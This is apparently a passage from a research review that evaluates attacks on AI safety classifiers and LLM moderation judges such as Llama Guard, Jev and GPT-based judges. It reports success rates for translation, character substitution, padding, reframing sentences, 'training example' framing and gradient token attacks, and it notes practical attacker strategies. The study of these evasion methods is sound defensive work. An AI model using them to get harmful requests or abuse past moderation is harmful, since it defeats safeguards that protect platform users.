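The test of obfuscation and padding used 100 harmful requests to a chatbot, not insults or spam. It excluded the two purpose-built classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, because each gives a single label and the test required answers to several questions. For the other six systems, Li and colleagues report attack success rates, so requests that a system misses even without an attack don't inflate the results.

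Translating the requests into Chinese got 8% to 14% of them through, with no clear difference between the systems. The other disguises that worked best against Jev were replacing letters with digits, which got 9% of requests through, and using a computer encoding, which got 10% through. Look-alike letters got none through. Li and colleagues conclude that neither Jev nor the LLM judges resist obfuscation better. In their first attempt at the translation test, the model they used as a translator silently refused 43% of the requests, and the LLM judges appeared to do far worse than Jev. The gap disappeared once every request was properly translated.

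The researchers added between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens of harmless text before, after or around each blocked request, and at most 5% of the requests then got through any system. They call this result inconclusive because padding should matter most for requests that a system only just blocks, and nearly all of these were far past the threshold. By their measure, only 5 of the 79 requests that Jev blocked were close to its threshold. They then tried short, blunt requests from another dataset, but those were even further from the threshold.

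A rate of 5% may also be due to chance. When Li and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests again, the LLM judges changed their decisions 5% to 9% of the time, and Jev did so 1% of the time. An attacker might therefore sometimes succeed by posting the same message twice. The same instability could explain part of the SinoGlyphBench results. When the text was disguised, 24% of the models' correct labels became wrong, but accuracy fell by only 5 points, so many wrong labels must have become right.

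The judges were much weaker against a change in what the message seemed to ask for. Adding one sentence that recast the harmful request as a general question about why anyone would do such a thing got 56% of the blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra and 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol. It got 15% to 28% past the GLM models and 9% past Jev. Letting such a message through isn't necessarily a mistake, since a general answer about motives may do little harm. The researchers didn't check what a chatbot would have replied.

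A separate test on phishing emails did include Llama Guard 3. Adding a sentence that presented the email as a training example made the model miss 62% of the phishing it had caught before. The same kind of sentence had no effect on Jev and made the LLM judges miss at most 28%. Both tricks are rule-based attacks, since each uses a fixed sentence that anyone can paste, but they exploit the model's understanding of language rather than its trouble with spelling.

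### Gradients against a moderator that anyone can download

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked Llama Guard 2 with full access to the model. The attack shifts the numbers that represent each token in the direction that most increases the model's error, then replaces each token with the real token nearest to the shifted numbers. It succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 statements about minority groups (80%), taken from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless machine-written text.

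This figure can't be compared directly with the other success rates, because Llama Guard 2 labelled only 69% of unaltered ToxiGen statements correctly. At that rate, it would have labelled about 1,384 of the 2,000 correctly, so the 1,609 successes must include some statements it had already mislabelled. Even if all 616 mislabelled statements count among the successes, the attack still changed 993 of the roughly 1,384 correct labels (72%), a very high rate for a model built for safety. The same method succeeded on 69% and 61% of statements against BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on ToxiGen, so the much larger language model offered no obvious protection.

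But a change in either direction counted as a success, even when a harmless statement was relabelled "unsafe", and nobody checked whether the altered statements kept their meaning. In one example, the attack replaced "observations" with "terms" and left the insult "imbeciles" intact, as an abuser would want, but nobody estimated how typical this is.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested Llama Guard 2 on texts that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa. They describe the transfer as negligible or near zero, which is true of the overall rates but not of the rates for toxic texts.

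| Model attacked first | Data | Transfer, all texts | Transfer, toxic texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Wikipedia comments | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa | Wikipedia comments | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| BERT | ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 8.3% | 30.8% |

The last column matters most to an abuser. Its Wikipedia figures are unreliable because they are based on a few dozen texts at most. Llama Guard 2's list of hazards doesn't cover ordinary rudeness, and the model detected only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before any attack. But on ToxiGen, a rate of 31% to 42% is serious for an attack that needs only one submission to the victim.

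An attacker may not need to rely on transfer, because anyone can download Llama Guard 2. If a platform uses the model unchanged, an attacker can run the gradient attack on a private copy and post only the finished text. Chen and colleagues' objection to gradients doesn't hold for a model whose parameters are public.

### What is left of the 2022 result?

ROCKET's spelling rules are probably much less effective against large language models, since DeepWordBug's similar edits barely changed how much GPT-4o missed. Heavier editing might work better, as the Chinese results suggest for the weaker models, but it would make the text harder to read.

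Padding messages with harmless text produced about 70% evasion on Perspective but almost none on the LLM judges. The systems differed, and so did the messages, and padding has little chance of working on requests that are far past the threshold for flagging. The arrangement of the text may matter most. The layout attack breaks up the harmful sentence and scatters it, while Li and colleagues kept the request in one piece. ROCKET also keeps the message together, so Li and colleagues' test is the closer match, and it suggests that adding 180 copies of "peace" would have little effect on a current LLM judge. But scattering the words would be a small change to ROCKET's method, and anyone could do it without a language model.

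Results from the newest models give some support to Chen and colleagues' broader claim that a simple attack can match a search while using fewer queries. Li and colleagues also ran a search that added sentences from a pool of nine, kept those that helped, and stopped after at most eight queries. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 11 of 50 requests when given the probabilities, and on 14 of 50 when given only the action taken, such as "block" or "review". The sentence about motives, which was in the pool, had worked on its own on 56% of the requests that GPT-6 Astra blocked. The two tests used different selections of requests and the search was crude, but the results at least show that searching isn't automatically better, and that an attacker who can't see the probabilities may lose little.

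The studies disagree most about how badly language models do overall. The layout attack got almost every text past the models, while disguised Chinese characters raised the rate of missed harmful texts by only 6.1 points. Part of the gap comes from the measures, since the layout figure counts every undetected text and the other counts only the increase. The layout attack also surrounded harmful text with harmless text, allowed up to three attempts and was tested on older models. Wang and colleagues submitted each disguised text once under each set of conditions and never revised it after a verdict, so their 6.1-point figure applies only to fixed disguises. An attacker who could keep trying would probably do better, but how much better may depend on the model. On the same look-alike characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept nearly all its correct labels, while GPT-5.4 mini lost half of its own.
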